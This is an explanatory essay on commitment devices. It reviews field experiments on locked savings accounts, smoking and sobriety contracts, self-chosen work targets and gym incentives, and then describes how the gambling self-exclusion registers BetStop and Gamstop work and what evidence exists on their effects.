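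## Do savers choose accounts they cannot withdraw from?

In trials in the Philippines and the United States, many people chose to lock up their savings, even when an ordinary account paid the same interest. Locking up savings is riskier than limiting one's time on distracting websites, because the saver may need the money before the account unlocks. Probably some savers wanted to keep themselves from spending the money later, and others wanted to keep it from their families.

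### A lock with nothing in return

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin designed an account called SEED (Save, Earn, Enjoy Deposits) with the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. Clients opening an account chose a date or a target balance, which they could not change later, and could withdraw nothing until they reached it. The bank made exceptions for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but it required a hospital bill, a death certificate or papers from a local official. No client used these exceptions in the first six months. SEED paid 4% interest a year, the same as an ordinary account, so clients earned nothing extra for accepting the restrictions.

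The trial covered 1,777 current and former clients who had answered a household survey. Marketers visited one randomly chosen group at home, talked to them about saving, helped them set a goal and then offered them SEED. They gave another group the same visit without the offer, and did not visit the rest. Of the 710 people offered SEED, 202 (28%) accepted. Nearly half of them were saving for a celebration, such as Christmas or a local fiesta. For a small fee, 167 also took a locked money box. Only the bank had the key, although anyone could have broken the box open.

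After twelve months, savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos more in the group assigned to the SEED offer than in the group that had no visit. This was only about 8 dollars, but it was about 80% of these clients' average starting balance of about 500 pesos. The estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. Savings in the group visited without the offer rose by 124 pesos more than in the group with no visit, and the remaining difference of 288 pesos between the two visited groups could easily be chance.

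The evidence that the lock increased savings is stronger on a measure that is less affected by a few large savers. People in the SEED group were 6.4 percentage points more likely than people who had only the visit to increase their savings by over a fifth, a statistically significant difference. Ashraf and colleagues found no sign that clients had simply moved money from their other accounts at the same bank, but they could not see what clients kept at home or at other banks.

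The lock prevented withdrawals but did not require further deposits, and after a year half of the accounts still held only the opening deposit of 100 pesos. Clients could have arranged automatic transfers from another account, but only two did, and many said they rarely used their other accounts. Of the 62 people who had chosen a target amount, six had reached it. Those 62 had a stronger reason to keep depositing, since they could not withdraw their money until they reached the target. They could have briefly borrowed the missing sum from a friend, but there was no evidence that anyone did. If the offer changed saving only for people who accepted it, they saved about 1,700 pesos more on average, and most of that must have come from the half who kept depositing.

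Clients renewed the lock on 109 of the 110 accounts that reached their chosen date within the year. This may be weak evidence that they liked the lock, because many of these accounts probably held only 100 pesos, about two dollars, and few people would make a trip to the bank to collect that.

The survey asked people to choose between 200 pesos immediately and 300 in a month, and between the same sums in six and seven months. About 27% were more patient about the distant choice than the near one, as present bias predicts. Women who answered this way were about 16 percentage points more likely to accept SEED than other women, but for men the difference was small and not significant. This is one of the few links between a measure of present bias and real demand for a commitment device, but it is significant only at the 10% level, and similar questions about rice and ice cream did not predict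 who would accept.

### Choosing the penalty oneself

SEED did not test whether people would save more if the commitment covered deposits as well as withdrawals. John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested this with 913 people in another part of Mindanao, most of them women who managed their household's budget. Everyone who agreed received a free ordinary account containing 100 pesos and a plan to save for a particular expense, with a date, an amount and regular instalments. John then offered half of the sample an account that made the instalments binding, and a quarter an account with the same rules as SEED. The remaining quarter received no further offer.

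People who accepted the instalment account chose their own penalty for failing. The minimum was 150 pesos, roughly a day's wage, or 250 pesos if their goal was above 2,500 pesos. If they fell three instalments behind, the bank closed the account, gave the penalty to charity and returned the rest. Like the other accounts, this one paid the market rate of 1.5%.

The table compares the two accounts. The last three rows show how everyone who received the offer and made a plan, including those who refused the account, differed from people who had neither offer.

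| | Instalment account | Withdrawal lock |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the account | 27% | 42% |
| Stopped after the opening deposit | 31% | 79% |
| Savings at the bank by the goal date | +429 pesos | +148 pesos |
| Chance of buying what they were saving for | +12 points | +13 points |
| Chance of borrowing to buy it | +4 points (not significant) | +12 points |

The withdrawal lock raised savings by about 33 pesos a month, almost the same as SEED's 34. But nearly all the extra purchases in that group involved a loan. A person who locks up money and then borrows for the same expense has not cut spending much, and may be paying a moneylender 10 to 20% a month. By contrast, the instalment account raised purchases by 12 percentage points, and about 8 of those points came from purchases made without borrowing. John also asked about savings kept elsewhere and found no sign that people had run them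 down, but the answers were too noisy to rule this out.

The average for the instalment account combines two very different outcomes. Of the 114 people who opened one, 51 completed their plan and 63 (55%) defaulted. Thirty-five of the defaulters never made a second deposit, and 31 lost everything they had paid in. When John offered a second round, about two-thirds of the people who had completed their plan signed up again, compared with 29% of the defaulters.

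### Why savers pick penalties that are too weak

About 80% of people with instalment accounts chose the smallest penalty allowed. John argues that many were partly naive, meaning that they knew they needed a penalty but overestimated their self-control and chose one too small to work.

Here is a version of her model with round numbers. A woman earns 1,000 pesos in each of two periods and wants something that costs 1,600 and is worth 1,800 to her. She must save 600 from the first period. In the second, she will then have something worth 1,800 instead of 1,000 pesos to spend, a gain of 800. When the first period comes, she marks that gain down by her present-bias factor β, so she saves only if the penalty D for not saving makes up the difference:

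$$D \ge 600 - 800\beta$$

A saver with a β of 1/2 needs a penalty of at least 200 pesos to stop her from spending the 600 pesos. If she believes her β is 0.6, she will calculate that 120 is enough. She chooses 120 because a larger penalty seems to add only risk, since she might lose her income and have to pay it. She then spends the 600 pesos and loses the 120 as well.

Even a small overestimate of β has the same result, because she always chooses the lowest penalty she thinks will work. A bank can also make her worse off by setting a minimum penalty. With a minimum of 150 pesos, she would still sign, default and lose 150. To prevent this loss, the minimum would have to be 200, which would make her save, or high enough to put her off signing.

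The model also predicts that people who know themselves better will sometimes refuse to sign. Suppose she has a 40% chance of losing her income in each period. She can then buy what she wants only 36% of the time, so the plan is worth 72 pesos to her on average, before penalties. The risk also makes saving less attractive, so the penalty needed to make her save rises to 240 pesos. If she knows this, she expects to lose an average of 96 pesos in penalties when her income fails, which is more than the plan is worth, and she refuses. If she wrongly believes that her β is 0.6, she thinks a penalty of 168 pesos is enough, expects to lose only 67, and signs. That penalty is too small to make her save, so she loses 168 pesos every time.

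To test this, John measured how well people knew themselves by asking them to imagine winning ten restaurant dinners to use over two years. They said how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. A larger gap meant the person admitted more temptation. Among people whose answers about money showed present bias, those who admitted more temptation were less likely to accept the instalment account, and less likely to accept it and then default. When they did accept it, they chose higher penalties. These results fit the model, but only about one person in six showed present bias, so the comparisons rest on few people.

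This measure is also the argument's weak point. The survey found present bias in only 22% of the defaulters, against 17% of the whole sample. John thinks it missed many who had it. Over a third of the sample took the earlier payment in every question, and such answers can't reveal a preference reversal.

Her case against bad luck as the cause of the defaults is stronger. Defaults caused by emergencies should have been spread over the months of saving, but they were concentrated at the start. About 3% of people reported an emergency each week, while 31% of the accounts failed after the opening deposit.

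Savers may have defaulted because they misjudged something other than their willpower. Those with less say in household decisions defaulted more often, perhaps because they learned only after signing that their family objected to weekly saving. People who accepted the account had been more optimistic about their future income than those who refused, but the defaulters had been no more optimistic than the people who finished. John points out that someone who knew her present bias exactly, but misjudged her income or the trouble of going to the bank, could still have signed and defaulted. However, if savers had known their present bias, those who admitted more temptation should have accepted the account more often, but they accepted it less often.

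Another, simpler explanation for the minimum penalties is that some people may have taken the lowest figure on the form without considering whether it would work. That would still have been a costly mistake, but it would be weak evidence of how they saw their own self-control.

### Does a stricter lock attract more money?

A saver who doubts that a penalty will stop her is safer with a complete ban on withdrawals, because she can't give in and pay to take the money out. Someone with no self-control problem should prefer the account with a penalty, since it leaves a way to reach the money in a crisis.

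Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits*, tested whether savers choose accounts that restrict withdrawals. In the first experiment, 495 members of an online survey panel of American adults decided how they would divide $50, $100 or $500 between two accounts, and a lottery determined which sum they received. The "Freedom Account" allowed withdrawals at any time after the first week. The "Goal Account" restricted withdrawals until a date they chose, up to a year away. Both usually paid about 22% interest. The experimenters set the rate above that of most credit cards so that people would not withdraw the money just to pay off debt.

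Each person saw only one version of the Goal Account. When the two accounts paid the same interest, people put 39% of the money into the Goal Account if early withdrawals carried a 10% penalty, 45% if the penalty was 20%, and 56% if early withdrawals were impossible. The difference between 39% and 45% could be chance, but 56% was significantly higher than both.

The rise in the Goal Account's share as the penalty increased is more informative than the fact that people used the account at all. Some may have put money there because the name sounded virtuous or because they thought the researchers wanted it. Beshears and colleagues see no obvious reason why these motives would grow with the penalty, since no participant knew other versions existed. The name might have seemed to suit a locked account better, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 17 percentage points.

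People would even give up a little interest. When the Goal Account paid 21% instead of 22%, they still put 28% of the money in it, despite the 10% penalty for early withdrawal.

When the Goal Account paid 23%, it attracted about 60% of the money no matter how strictly it limited withdrawals. Beshears and colleagues explain this by supposing that the sample included two kinds of people. The extra interest attracts people who see no need for limits, and they deposit less as the limits get stricter, while people who want limits deposit more. The two effects roughly cancel out. Tax-advantaged retirement accounts offer a similar premium.

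A second experiment with 550 other people confirmed the main result. At equal interest, people put 46% of their money into the Goal Account when early withdrawals carried a 10% penalty and 54% when they were banned. When people could use both kinds of Goal Account, they put 34% of the money into the one with the ban and 16% into the one with the penalty.

The experimenters also offered a Goal Account that allowed early withdrawals in a financial emergency. People only had to type a statement that they had an emergency, and nobody checked. They put 45% of their money into this account, significantly less than into the one that banned early withdrawals completely. Standard theory predicts the opposite, because an exception for emergencies should make a restricted account more attractive. But people who don't trust themselves with the money may not trust themselves to judge what counts as an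 emergency either. SEED required a hospital bill or a death certificate for its exceptions, which made it much harder for savers to withdraw by persuading themselves that they had an emergency.

For half of these people, the experimenters ignored the chosen division and put all the money into the Freedom Account. This group withdrew the money sooner than people who got the division they had chosen, so the locks slowed withdrawals. The emergency version made no marked difference. As in the Philippines, nobody could see whether people offset the locked money by saving less or borrowing more elsewhere.

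Participants were saving small windfalls at an interest rate no bank offers, so the percentages would not carry over to ordinary savings. The ranking of the accounts is more useful. Many participants preferred to have less access to their own money, even without compensation.

The reverse happened in a school savings programme in Uganda. In Karlan and Linden's *Loose Knots* (2025), children saved for educational expenses in one of two kinds of account, one that paid out in vouchers for school supplies and one that paid out in cash. The trial took place in 136 rural or near-rural primary schools, according to *Karlan and Linden (2014) on Savings for Education in Uganda* (2015), a blog summary of an early version of the paper.

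Children saved more in the cash account than in the voucher account. When the programme also reached out to parents, children with the cash account spent more on school supplies and scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on tests, with a standard error of 0.04. The voucher account did not produce these gains. The working-paper version of *Loose Knots* reports no effects of either account on secondary outcomes, so the benefit was narrow.

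The two results are compatible because the restrictions were different. The Americans gave up access to their money until a date they had chosen, after which they could spend it on anything. A voucher cannot be turned back into money, so it is of little use to a child who already has exercise books or whose family needs food. Beshears and colleagues similarly argue that people may value commitment and still dislike being told what to buy.

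### Guarding money from oneself or from relatives

People may also lock up money to keep it from others. A woman whose husband would spend her savings, or whose cousins would ask to borrow them, can have stable preferences and still prefer an account she cannot withdraw from, because she can then truthfully say that the money is unavailable. This is a strategic commitment and is not evidence of present bias.

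Economists had already found this motive in savings clubs whose members pay in regularly and take turns receiving the pot. Anderson and Baland studied such clubs in Kenya in a 2002 paper that both Philippine papers discuss. They argued that wives used the clubs to keep money from husbands who preferred to spend it. Married women were much more likely to join than single women.

SEED's clients do not fit that pattern well. Married women were, if anything, less likely to accept than single women, though the difference was not significant. Ashraf and colleagues report that wives held the money in 84% of households in the region, so many had little need to hide it from their husbands. They suggest that managing the budget makes women more aware of their own lapses. But most single women in the Philippines live with relatives and may have wanted to keep money from them. Only 34 people in the sample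 lived with no other adult, too few to settle the question.

John's trial separates the two motives better because it offered both kinds of account. The account with a withdrawal lock kept money out of relatives' reach and let the saver deposit whenever she liked. The instalment account pushed her to keep paying in, but it protected her money poorly from a determined relative because she could withdraw it at any time by defaulting.

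The two accounts appealed to different people. Those who expected heavy requests for money from relatives, friends and neighbours were about 12 percentage points more likely to accept the withdrawal lock (significant at the 10% level), but no more likely to accept the instalment account. The measure of self-knowledge predicted who would accept the instalment account. It did not significantly predict who would accept the lock, but the sample for the lock was only half as large.

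Women with more say in household decisions were also more likely to accept the withdrawal lock, which is harder to interpret because women with less say would seem to need the protection more. John suggests that a woman needs some independence to build up savings of her own. That is plausible, but the explanation does not add much support because it could also have fit the opposite result.

The American experiments come closest to isolating people's wish to protect money from themselves. People took part privately over the internet, and the Freedom Account would have been as hard for relatives to notice as the Goal Account, so anyone who wanted only to hide money could have used the Freedom Account. The results were the same without the few participants who shared a household.

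In the Philippines, by contrast, the 28% who accepted SEED and the 42% who accepted John's version of it probably include people with each motive. More people accepted John's version than the instalment account, which was better suited to overcoming their own procrastination. This may be partly because John's version required a smaller opening deposit.

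## Will people stake their own money on what they do?

John's instalment account took money from people who stopped saving. People can make the same arrangement for anything that someone else can check, such as smoking or going to the gym. Some of the savers may have wanted to protect their money from relatives, but that isn't a reason to sign a contract to quit smoking. Contracts about personal habits are therefore a better test of whether people want to restrict themselves.

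Economists call an agreement to stake money on one's own behavior a commitment contract. It sets a goal, a date and a way of checking. People who fail lose money, and those who succeed only get their own money back. Bryan and colleagues use the term only for agreements with a second party. They note that a court will not enforce such a contract unless the second party also gets something out of it, though a token benefit is enough.

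Many people have plans that such a contract might help them carry out. About 70% of American smokers told pollsters they wanted to quit, according to figures that Bryan and colleagues collected, but only about one attempt in twenty succeeds.

### A deposit against smoking

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a contract for smokers with the Green Bank of Caraga, the bank that had offered SEED. Its marketers recruited 2,000 smokers on the street in Mindanao and offered the contract to 781 of them, chosen at random. A smoker who accepted opened an account with at least 50 pesos, about a dollar, and the bank encouraged him to add his usual cigarette money every week for six months. The account paid no interest and allowed no withdrawals. After six months he was due to take a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. The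 bank returned all his money if he passed and gave it all to charity if he failed or did not take the test.

Only 83 people (11%) signed. Most had a bank employee visit every week to collect the deposit, and only 4% of those who would have had to go to a branch signed. Signers were keener to quit than those who refused, and 74% of them expected to quit within six months, compared with 48%. They were also more likely to say they already avoided places that made them want to smoke, as one would expect of people who know their own weakness. This difference was weaker once Giné and colleagues controlled for other characteristics.

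Fifty-four of the 83 (65%) failed the six-month test and lost their money, a higher share than the 55% who defaulted on John's instalment account. Those who failed had deposited about 280 pesos on average, and those who passed about 1,080. Most of those who failed stopped depositing early, which limited their losses. Giné and colleagues did not assign the deposits at random, so a large deposit may have helped people quit, or people who were succeeding may have been more willing to keep depositing.

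The best measure of whether the contract worked is a surprise urine test six months after it ended. Smokers could pass the first test by stopping for a few days, but they had only a day or two of warning before the second, and no deposit at stake. Smokers offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass the surprise test than the control group, of whom 9% to 15% passed. Both ranges depend on how one counts the many people who did not take the test. If they all count as smokers, the effect is about 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.8, which is barely significant.

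The contract itself can hardly explain the whole of that effect. Only 21 of the 83 people who signed passed the second test. Even if none of them would have quit otherwise, they could have raised the pass rate among the 781 by at most

$$\frac{21}{781} \approx 2.7\ \text{percentage points},$$

which is less than the smallest estimate. The rest must come from people who turned the contract down, or from chance. In the largest of the trial's three rounds, 10.7% of those who refused passed the second test, compared with 8.5% of the control group. Giné and colleagues suggest that hearing about the contract may have made quitting seem more attractive or more feasible. With a margin of error this large, chance is at least as good an explanation. Two of the three researchers also had ties to stickK.com, a website that offers commitment contracts, which they disclosed.

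### Choosing a pay scheme that can only pay less

A smoker signs a contract like this once and learns six months later whether it was a good idea. In *Self-Control at Work*, Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) gave workers the same kind of choice many times. They ran a 13-month experiment at a data-entry firm in Mysore, India, where workers typed information from scanned images into forms. Workers earned 0.03 rupees for each correct field, plus 15 rupees for coming in.

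On randomly chosen days, workers could set themselves a target. If they reached it, they earned the usual rate. If they fell short, they earned half the rate on everything they had typed that day. For a worker who types e fields with a target of X, the day's pay in rupees is

$$
\text{pay} =
\begin{cases}
15 + 0.03\,e & \text{if } e \ge X \\
15 + 0.015\,e & \text{if } e < X
\end{cases}
$$

A worker who sets a target of 5,000 fields and types 4,900 earns 88.50 rupees instead of the 162 paid without a target, while one who types 5,000 earns 165 either way. Setting a target never increases the pay for a given level of output, and workers who did not want one could enter zero.

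A time-consistent worker should always set a target of zero. But a present-biased worker may want a target that makes stopping early expensive, because the effort of typing is immediate and the wages come only on payday.

Workers set a target 36% of the time when they were present to choose, or 28% if absences count as refusals. The rate varied widely among workers, with 16% never setting a target and a quarter setting one at least 60% of the time.

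Being able to set a target raised workers' average output by 2%. If it had no effect on days when they didn't set one, it raised output by about 6% on the days when they did. Kaur and colleagues later raised the piece rate by a third on random days, and output rose by 11%, or about a third of a percent for each 1% of extra pay. To get 6% more output through pay alone, the firm would have had to raise the rate by about 18%. Workers therefore valued their wages, relative to the effort of earning them, at least 18% more when they chose the target than when they were typing, which means a β of about 0.85 or less in the β-δ formula.

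The workers rarely lost money. They missed the targets they chose only 2.6% of the time, although Kaur and colleagues estimate that they would have missed the same targets 9.1% of the time without a penalty. When the experimenters set the targets, workers missed them between 9% and 14% of the time, and their earnings did not rise significantly. A data-entry worker knew roughly how much she could type, committed for a single day, and could choose a lower target next time. The smokers, by contrast, had to give up an addiction for months, and most had no good way to predict whether they could.

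#### Were the right people choosing targets?

People might set a target to please a manager, or because it sounds like the proper thing to do. The firm hired these workers for a single fixed job and gave them no reference letters, so they had less reason to impress anyone. How they worked over the week is better evidence. Kaur and colleagues randomly assigned them to be paid on Tuesdays, Thursdays or Saturdays, and output was about 8% higher at the end of each worker's pay week than at the beginning. Plain impatience could explain this only if the workers discounted the future by 4% a day, which compounds to more than a millionfold in a year.

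The workers whose output rose most on paydays, and who therefore seemed to have the most trouble working for distant wages, were about 14 percentage points more likely to set a target. Having the choice raised their output by about 480 fields a day (9% of the average) relative to the other workers, who gained nothing from it. A wish to please the manager would not explain why the targets helped only the first group.

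Workers also seem to have learned this by trial and error. At first, both groups chose targets about equally often. After two months, the workers with large payday effects chose them 21 percentage points more often than the others, who had gradually lost interest. Answers to survey questions about earlier and later sums of money, like those in the SEED trial, did not significantly predict who would choose a target.

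Output rose steadily through the pay week, which fits the simple theory less well. The β-δ formula predicts a jump on payday itself, while a hyperbola predicts something closer to a steady climb.

The other result concerns when workers chose. Some had to set their target the evening before, and others on the morning itself. Present bias should make people more willing to bind themselves further in advance, but overall workers were no more willing in the evening. Kaur and colleagues think this is because the evening choice was riskier, since the office network was sometimes slow and workers could see how it was running only when they arrived. Workers on computers that the network affected little were 6.6 percentage points more likely to set a target in the evening than in the morning, while those on badly affected computers were 1.6 points less likely. For the second group, the option value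 of waiting until morning seems to have cancelled out the advantage of committing early. The researchers worked out this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

### Giving up a certain payment to stay sober

The data-entry workers risked lower pay, but a worker who was sure of reaching the target gave up nothing. Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, asked people to give up money even if they did everything right. He recruited 229 men who drove cycle rickshaws in Chennai, India, and reported having three to nearly nine standard drinks a day. For three weeks, they came to an office every evening except Sunday and took a breathalyser test.

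Schilbach paid one group 90 rupees a visit regardless of their sobriety test results. He paid a second group 60 rupees if they had been drinking and 120 if they were sober. Men in a third group spent three days on the second scheme and then chose, for each of the next two weeks, between keeping it and taking a fixed payment. They made this choice for three different fixed payments, and a random draw decided which choice counted. The table shows, for each choice, how many rupees a man gained or lost per visit by choosing the sobriety scheme over the fixed payment.

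| Fixed payment he turned down | If he arrived sober | If he had been drinking |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | +30 | −30 |
| 120 | 0 | −60 |
| 150 | −30 | −90 |

Choosing the sobriety scheme over 90 rupees proves little, because anyone who expected to be sober more than half the time would earn more from it. Like the targets in Mysore, the scheme could never pay more than the alternative when that was 120 rupees, yet about half of the men chose it. About a third chose it even over 150 rupees, giving up at least 180 rupees over six visits, when they earned about 300 on a normal day.

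This is the clearest case so far of people paying for a restriction, and it is unusual. Schilbach cites an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger in which more than half of the participants accepted a restriction on their future work when it was free, but only 9% did when it cost 25 cents. In the nearest parallel he mentions, most of a group of Kenyan dairy farmers accepted a 15% lower price in order to be paid less often.

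The men in Chennai may have chosen the sobriety scheme to look good to the staff who tested their breath every evening, but this would have cost them a tenth of a day's income per visit. The choices were a little less costly than they looked, because Schilbach carried out the choice involving 90 rupees nine times out of ten. But the men did not know this, and he had told them to take every choice seriously. He also counted anyone who missed the session or gave inconsistent answers as refusing the scheme, so his figures are, if anything, too low.

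The sobriety payments raised the share of men who arrived sober by 13 percentage points, or about a third. But the men drank almost as much overall as before, and mostly started later in the day. If they had hoped to drink less, the scheme did not help them, and an evening breath test could not have stopped them from drinking afterwards.

Every man could save money in a box at the office and receive a bonus of 10% or 20% on it at the end of the study. Men with sobriety payments saved over 50% more a day than men who received similar amounts regardless of drinking. Their earnings had not risen significantly and they were spending about as much on alcohol, so extra money explains little of the difference. Half of the men, chosen at random, had boxes that they could not open until the study ended. The locked boxes also raised savings, but not for men who already had the sobriety payments. Schilbach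 concludes that alcohol itself makes people more present-biased. If so, a man who commits himself to arriving sober is also protecting his savings, and he has less need for a lock.

### Deposits compared with rewards

It is strange to stake your own money on changing a habit when someone else might pay you to change it, as employers and health insurers often do. Giné and colleagues describe two American trials by Kevin Volpp and colleagues that paid smokers to quit. Modest bonuses produced only short-term success. A larger bonus, of 250 dollars for passing a six-month test and 400 for passing another at twelve months, also raised the number who were still not smoking later.

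Halpern, French and colleagues (2015) compared deposits and rewards in *Randomized Trial of Four Financial-Incentive Programs for Smoking Cessation*, which enrolled 2,538 employees of the pharmacy company CVS Caremark and their friends and relatives. Smokers in the reward programmes could earn about 800 dollars for quitting. Those in the deposit programmes had to put down 150 dollars of their own, which they would get back with another 650 dollars if they quit. The deposit programmes were not pure commitment devices, since smokers who quit gained far more than their deposit, but having to put money down still deterred most people. About 90% of smokers assigned to a reward programme accepted it, compared with about 14% of those assigned to a deposit programme.

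After six months, 15.7% of the people assigned to rewards had quit and stayed off cigarettes, compared with 10.2% of those assigned to deposits and 6% of those who received only the usual help. But deposits seem to have worked better than rewards for the few people willing to make one. Halpern and colleagues estimated that, among smokers who would have accepted either programme, deposits raised the quit rate by about 13 percentage points more than rewards did, with a plausible range of roughly 3 to 23 points.

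The deposit programmes reached too few people to make up for this, so an employer who wants as many people as possible to quit should offer the reward. Deposits have an advantage when nobody will pay for rewards, because the participants put up the money themselves and the sponsor pays little. The smokers in Giné and colleagues' study were poor, and the bank paid them nothing for quitting, yet nearly as large a share signed up as in the American trial.

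### After the contract ends

A contract that changes behaviour only while money is at stake has to be renewed indefinitely. Of the 29 smokers in the Philippines who got their deposits back, 14 passed the surprise test six months later. Giné and colleagues interviewed three of the 29. Two were still not smoking and thought they would have quit sooner or later without the contract. The third worked in a go-go bar where customers and colleagues kept offering her cigarettes. She had resisted them for fear of losing her savings, but started again soon after her first year without smoking and was smoking about 20 a day when interviewed.

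In Chennai, Schilbach found no sign that the sobriety payments reduced drinking after they stopped.

*Incentives, Commitments, and Habit Formation in Exercise* (Royer, Stehr and Sydnor, 2015) reports an experiment that paid employees of a large American company to use its gym for four weeks. The payments got people exercising but had only small effects once they ended. The researchers then offered some of the employees a contract to stake their own money on continuing to go, with the money going to charity if they stopped. Only about 12% accepted, but the group offered the contract went on exercising more, and the difference was still detectable several years later.

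This is the most encouraging evidence that a commitment contract can turn a temporary change into a habit. The change is surprisingly large, though, given that seven in eight people declined the offer. Either the contract had a very large effect on the few who signed, or the offer affected some who did not, as it may have done in the Philippines. A later gym experiment by Carrera and co-authors gives reason to doubt that everyone who signs such a contract wants the commitment it imposes.

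People may not need to stake money on goals that take only a single action. Derksen, Kerwin and colleagues (2025), in *Healthcare Appointments as Commitment Devices*, studied men in Malawi at high risk of HIV who had not been getting tested. They randomly offered some men an ordinary testing appointment and others a hard commitment, in which they put down money that they would lose if they did not come. Most of the men who accepted the hard commitment lost their money. Appointments more than doubled the share who got tested, and most of the increase came from men who had shown that they wanted a commitment device.

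An appointment is a soft commitment, but it sets a day for the test, so a man who puts it off has to break an arrangement. The men who lost their deposits had accepted a real penalty and still did not go. For many of them, the deposit was probably too small to overcome whatever kept them away. John's savers made the same mistake when they chose the minimum penalty.

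## Who asks to be locked out of gambling or phone apps, and does it work?

A deposit like the one in Malawi still leaves a man free to stay at home. Someone who wants to stop gambling can choose a stricter commitment device, which regulators call self-exclusion, and ask betting companies to refuse his bets. Joining is free and he forfeits nothing if he tries to bet, but the company faces a penalty if it lets him.

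Far more people have signed up to be locked out of gambling than signed up for any of the contracts in the trials. Gamstop (2026), which runs the British self-exclusion register for online gambling, reported in July 2026 that 614,738 people were on it. The Australian equivalent, BetStop, had 40,160 active exclusions on 30 June 2026, according to the Australian Communications and Media Authority's *BetStop* (2026). It is much harder to say how these people would have gambled without the registers.

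### How a register shuts someone out

BetStop opened in August 2023 and covers all of the close to 200 companies licensed in Australia for online or phone betting. *Report of the Statutory Review of BetStop* (Eccles, 2025) describes how it works. A person gives their name, date of birth, address, email address and phone number, proves their identity with a document such as a driving licence, and chooses an exclusion of anything from three months to life. More than half of registrants finish in under five minutes. During the exclusion, no licensed company may open an account for the person, take a bet from them or send them direct marketing. Companies must also close any accounts the person already has and return the balance.

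Gambling companies never receive the list of people who have registered, since sending it to 200 firms would put everyone's privacy at risk. Instead, a company submits its customers' details, and the register's operator answers whether they match an excluded person. Companies pay according to how often they check, which gives them an incentive to check less, though doing so raises their risk of taking an illegal bet.

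ACMA investigates breaches, and its responses vary. The betting company Dabble paid a 1.07 million Australian dollar penalty (Dawson, 2026, *Dabble fined in Australia for gambling self-exclusion breaches*). Another, Palmerbet, kept an excluded customer's account open for 17 months and took 312 bets from them in the last three months. ACMA accepted a formal undertaking from Palmerbet instead of fining it (Tupikova, 2026, *ACMA Finds Palmerbet Took 312 Bets From a BetStop-Registered Customer*).

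A registrant who wants to leave early must normally wait three months. They must then discuss the decision with a counsellor, psychologist or family doctor, sign a statutory declaration that they have done so, and wait another seven days. If they named a support person when they registered, the operator tells that person about the request. The three-month wait does not apply to anyone who has been on the register before, so a second exclusion is easier to end early than the first. Eccles recommends ending that exemption.

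Gamstop offers fewer choices of length and does not release anyone before the chosen term ends. Gamblers must join separate schemes to be barred from physical premises. SENSE, the scheme for British casinos, shuts people out for at least six months, and another scheme covers betting shops.

| | BetStop | Gamstop Online | Gamstop Betting Shops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Licensed online and phone betting in Australia | Licensed online gambling in Britain | About 6,000 British betting shops |
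| Length of exclusion | Three months to life | Six months, one year or five years | Up to 18 months |
| People excluded | 40,160 (June 2026) | 614,738 (July 2026) | Over 9,000 (around the start of 2026) |

Someone on the BetStop register can still bet in a pub or play online keno, a lottery-style game with draws every few minutes. Some keno sites let a customer spend up to 1,000 Australian dollars every three minutes. Eccles wants the register to cover online keno.

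### Who signs up, and when

Many people choose the longest exclusion they can get. Of the 65,430 people who had registered with BetStop by the end of June 2026, 38% chose a lifetime exclusion and 18% the minimum of three months. More than half of those on Gamstop have chosen five years, its maximum. In an evaluation that Gamstop published, over 40% of respondents wanted a longer exclusion because they found it stressful to know that theirs would end. Gamstop has since let people renew a five-year exclusion automatically, and more than half of five-year registrants were choosing to do so by the end of 2025, according to Focus Gaming News' *Sharp rise in gambling self-exclusions among younger people in the UK*.

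These people give up all the value of keeping the option to gamble, which makes sense only if they expect to learn nothing that would change their minds. Younger registrants are less sure, and 38% of those under 25 choose Gamstop's six-month minimum, compared with about a quarter of all registrants.

People tend to sign up after a temptation rather than before it. During the 2026 World Cup, Gamstop's registrations usually fell while England were playing and rose afterwards, especially on the next working day. A gambler who fully foresaw the temptation would register before the tournament, as Odysseus had himself tied up before he reached the Sirens. Many registrants seem to need a loss to convince them, or perhaps they find it easier to give up betting when no match is on.

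In ACMA's *National Self-exclusion Register research* (2025), a survey of 381 current and former BetStop registrants, 55% scored as problem gamblers on a standard questionnaire about gambling harm and another 14% as at moderate risk. Thirteen percent had not bet online or by phone in the year before they registered. They were more likely than regular gamblers to have joined to stop the marketing, so they may have had no betting to give up.

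Most Australians with a gambling problem are not on the BetStop register. AAP's *Lotteries under scrutiny for problem gambling register* reports more than 500,000 high-risk gamblers in the country. If 55% of active registrants are problem gamblers, that is about 22,000 people, or less than 5% of the total. This comparison is rough because the survey was small and many high-risk gamblers may not bet online. Only a third of people who had bet in the past year had heard of BetStop, so lack of awareness probably keeps more people off the register than unwillingness does.

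### Do they gamble less?

Most registrants say they gamble less after excluding themselves. In ACMA's *Self-excluded gamblers reporting a better quality of life* (2025), a summary of the same survey, 81% said they had completely stopped betting on sports and races, and 96% said they had stopped or cut down. In an evaluation of Gamstop by the research agency Sonnet, 82% of the more than 3,300 users surveyed had stopped or reduced their gambling, according to SBC News' *GAMSTOP nets ‘best outcomes’ in independent evaluation of self-exclusion* (2021).

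Neither survey had a comparison group, so they can't show how much of the change came from the register. People who register have usually decided to gamble less, and some would have managed it anyway. Many also register at an unusually bad time. ACMA's researchers interviewed some BetStop users who had signed up after a considerable loss.

Suppose a man loses 200 dollars in most weeks but 1,000 in one week out of ten, at random. His average weekly loss is 280. If he registers after a 1,000-dollar week, his losses the following week will be 72% lower on average, even if the register has no effect. This random variation can't explain why weekly bettors stopped altogether, though a firm decision to quit could.

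The researchers invited 12,876 people who had agreed to take part in research, and 3% responded. Almost nine in ten respondents were still on the register, so the results include few people who had left it and gone back to betting. The survey doesn't show how the 97% who didn't respond were doing. Assuming they were all still betting would be much too harsh, because it would put the share of invited registrants who had stopped at about 2%.

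ACMA also surveyed 533 online gamblers who had never registered, but mainly to learn what they knew about the register and what they thought of it. They would not make a good control group, since most had probably never tried to stop. A better test would offer immediate help with registering to a random half of the people who call a gambling helpline. Researchers could then compare everyone in the two groups, whether or not they registered, as in the smoking trial. Nobody would be kept off the register.

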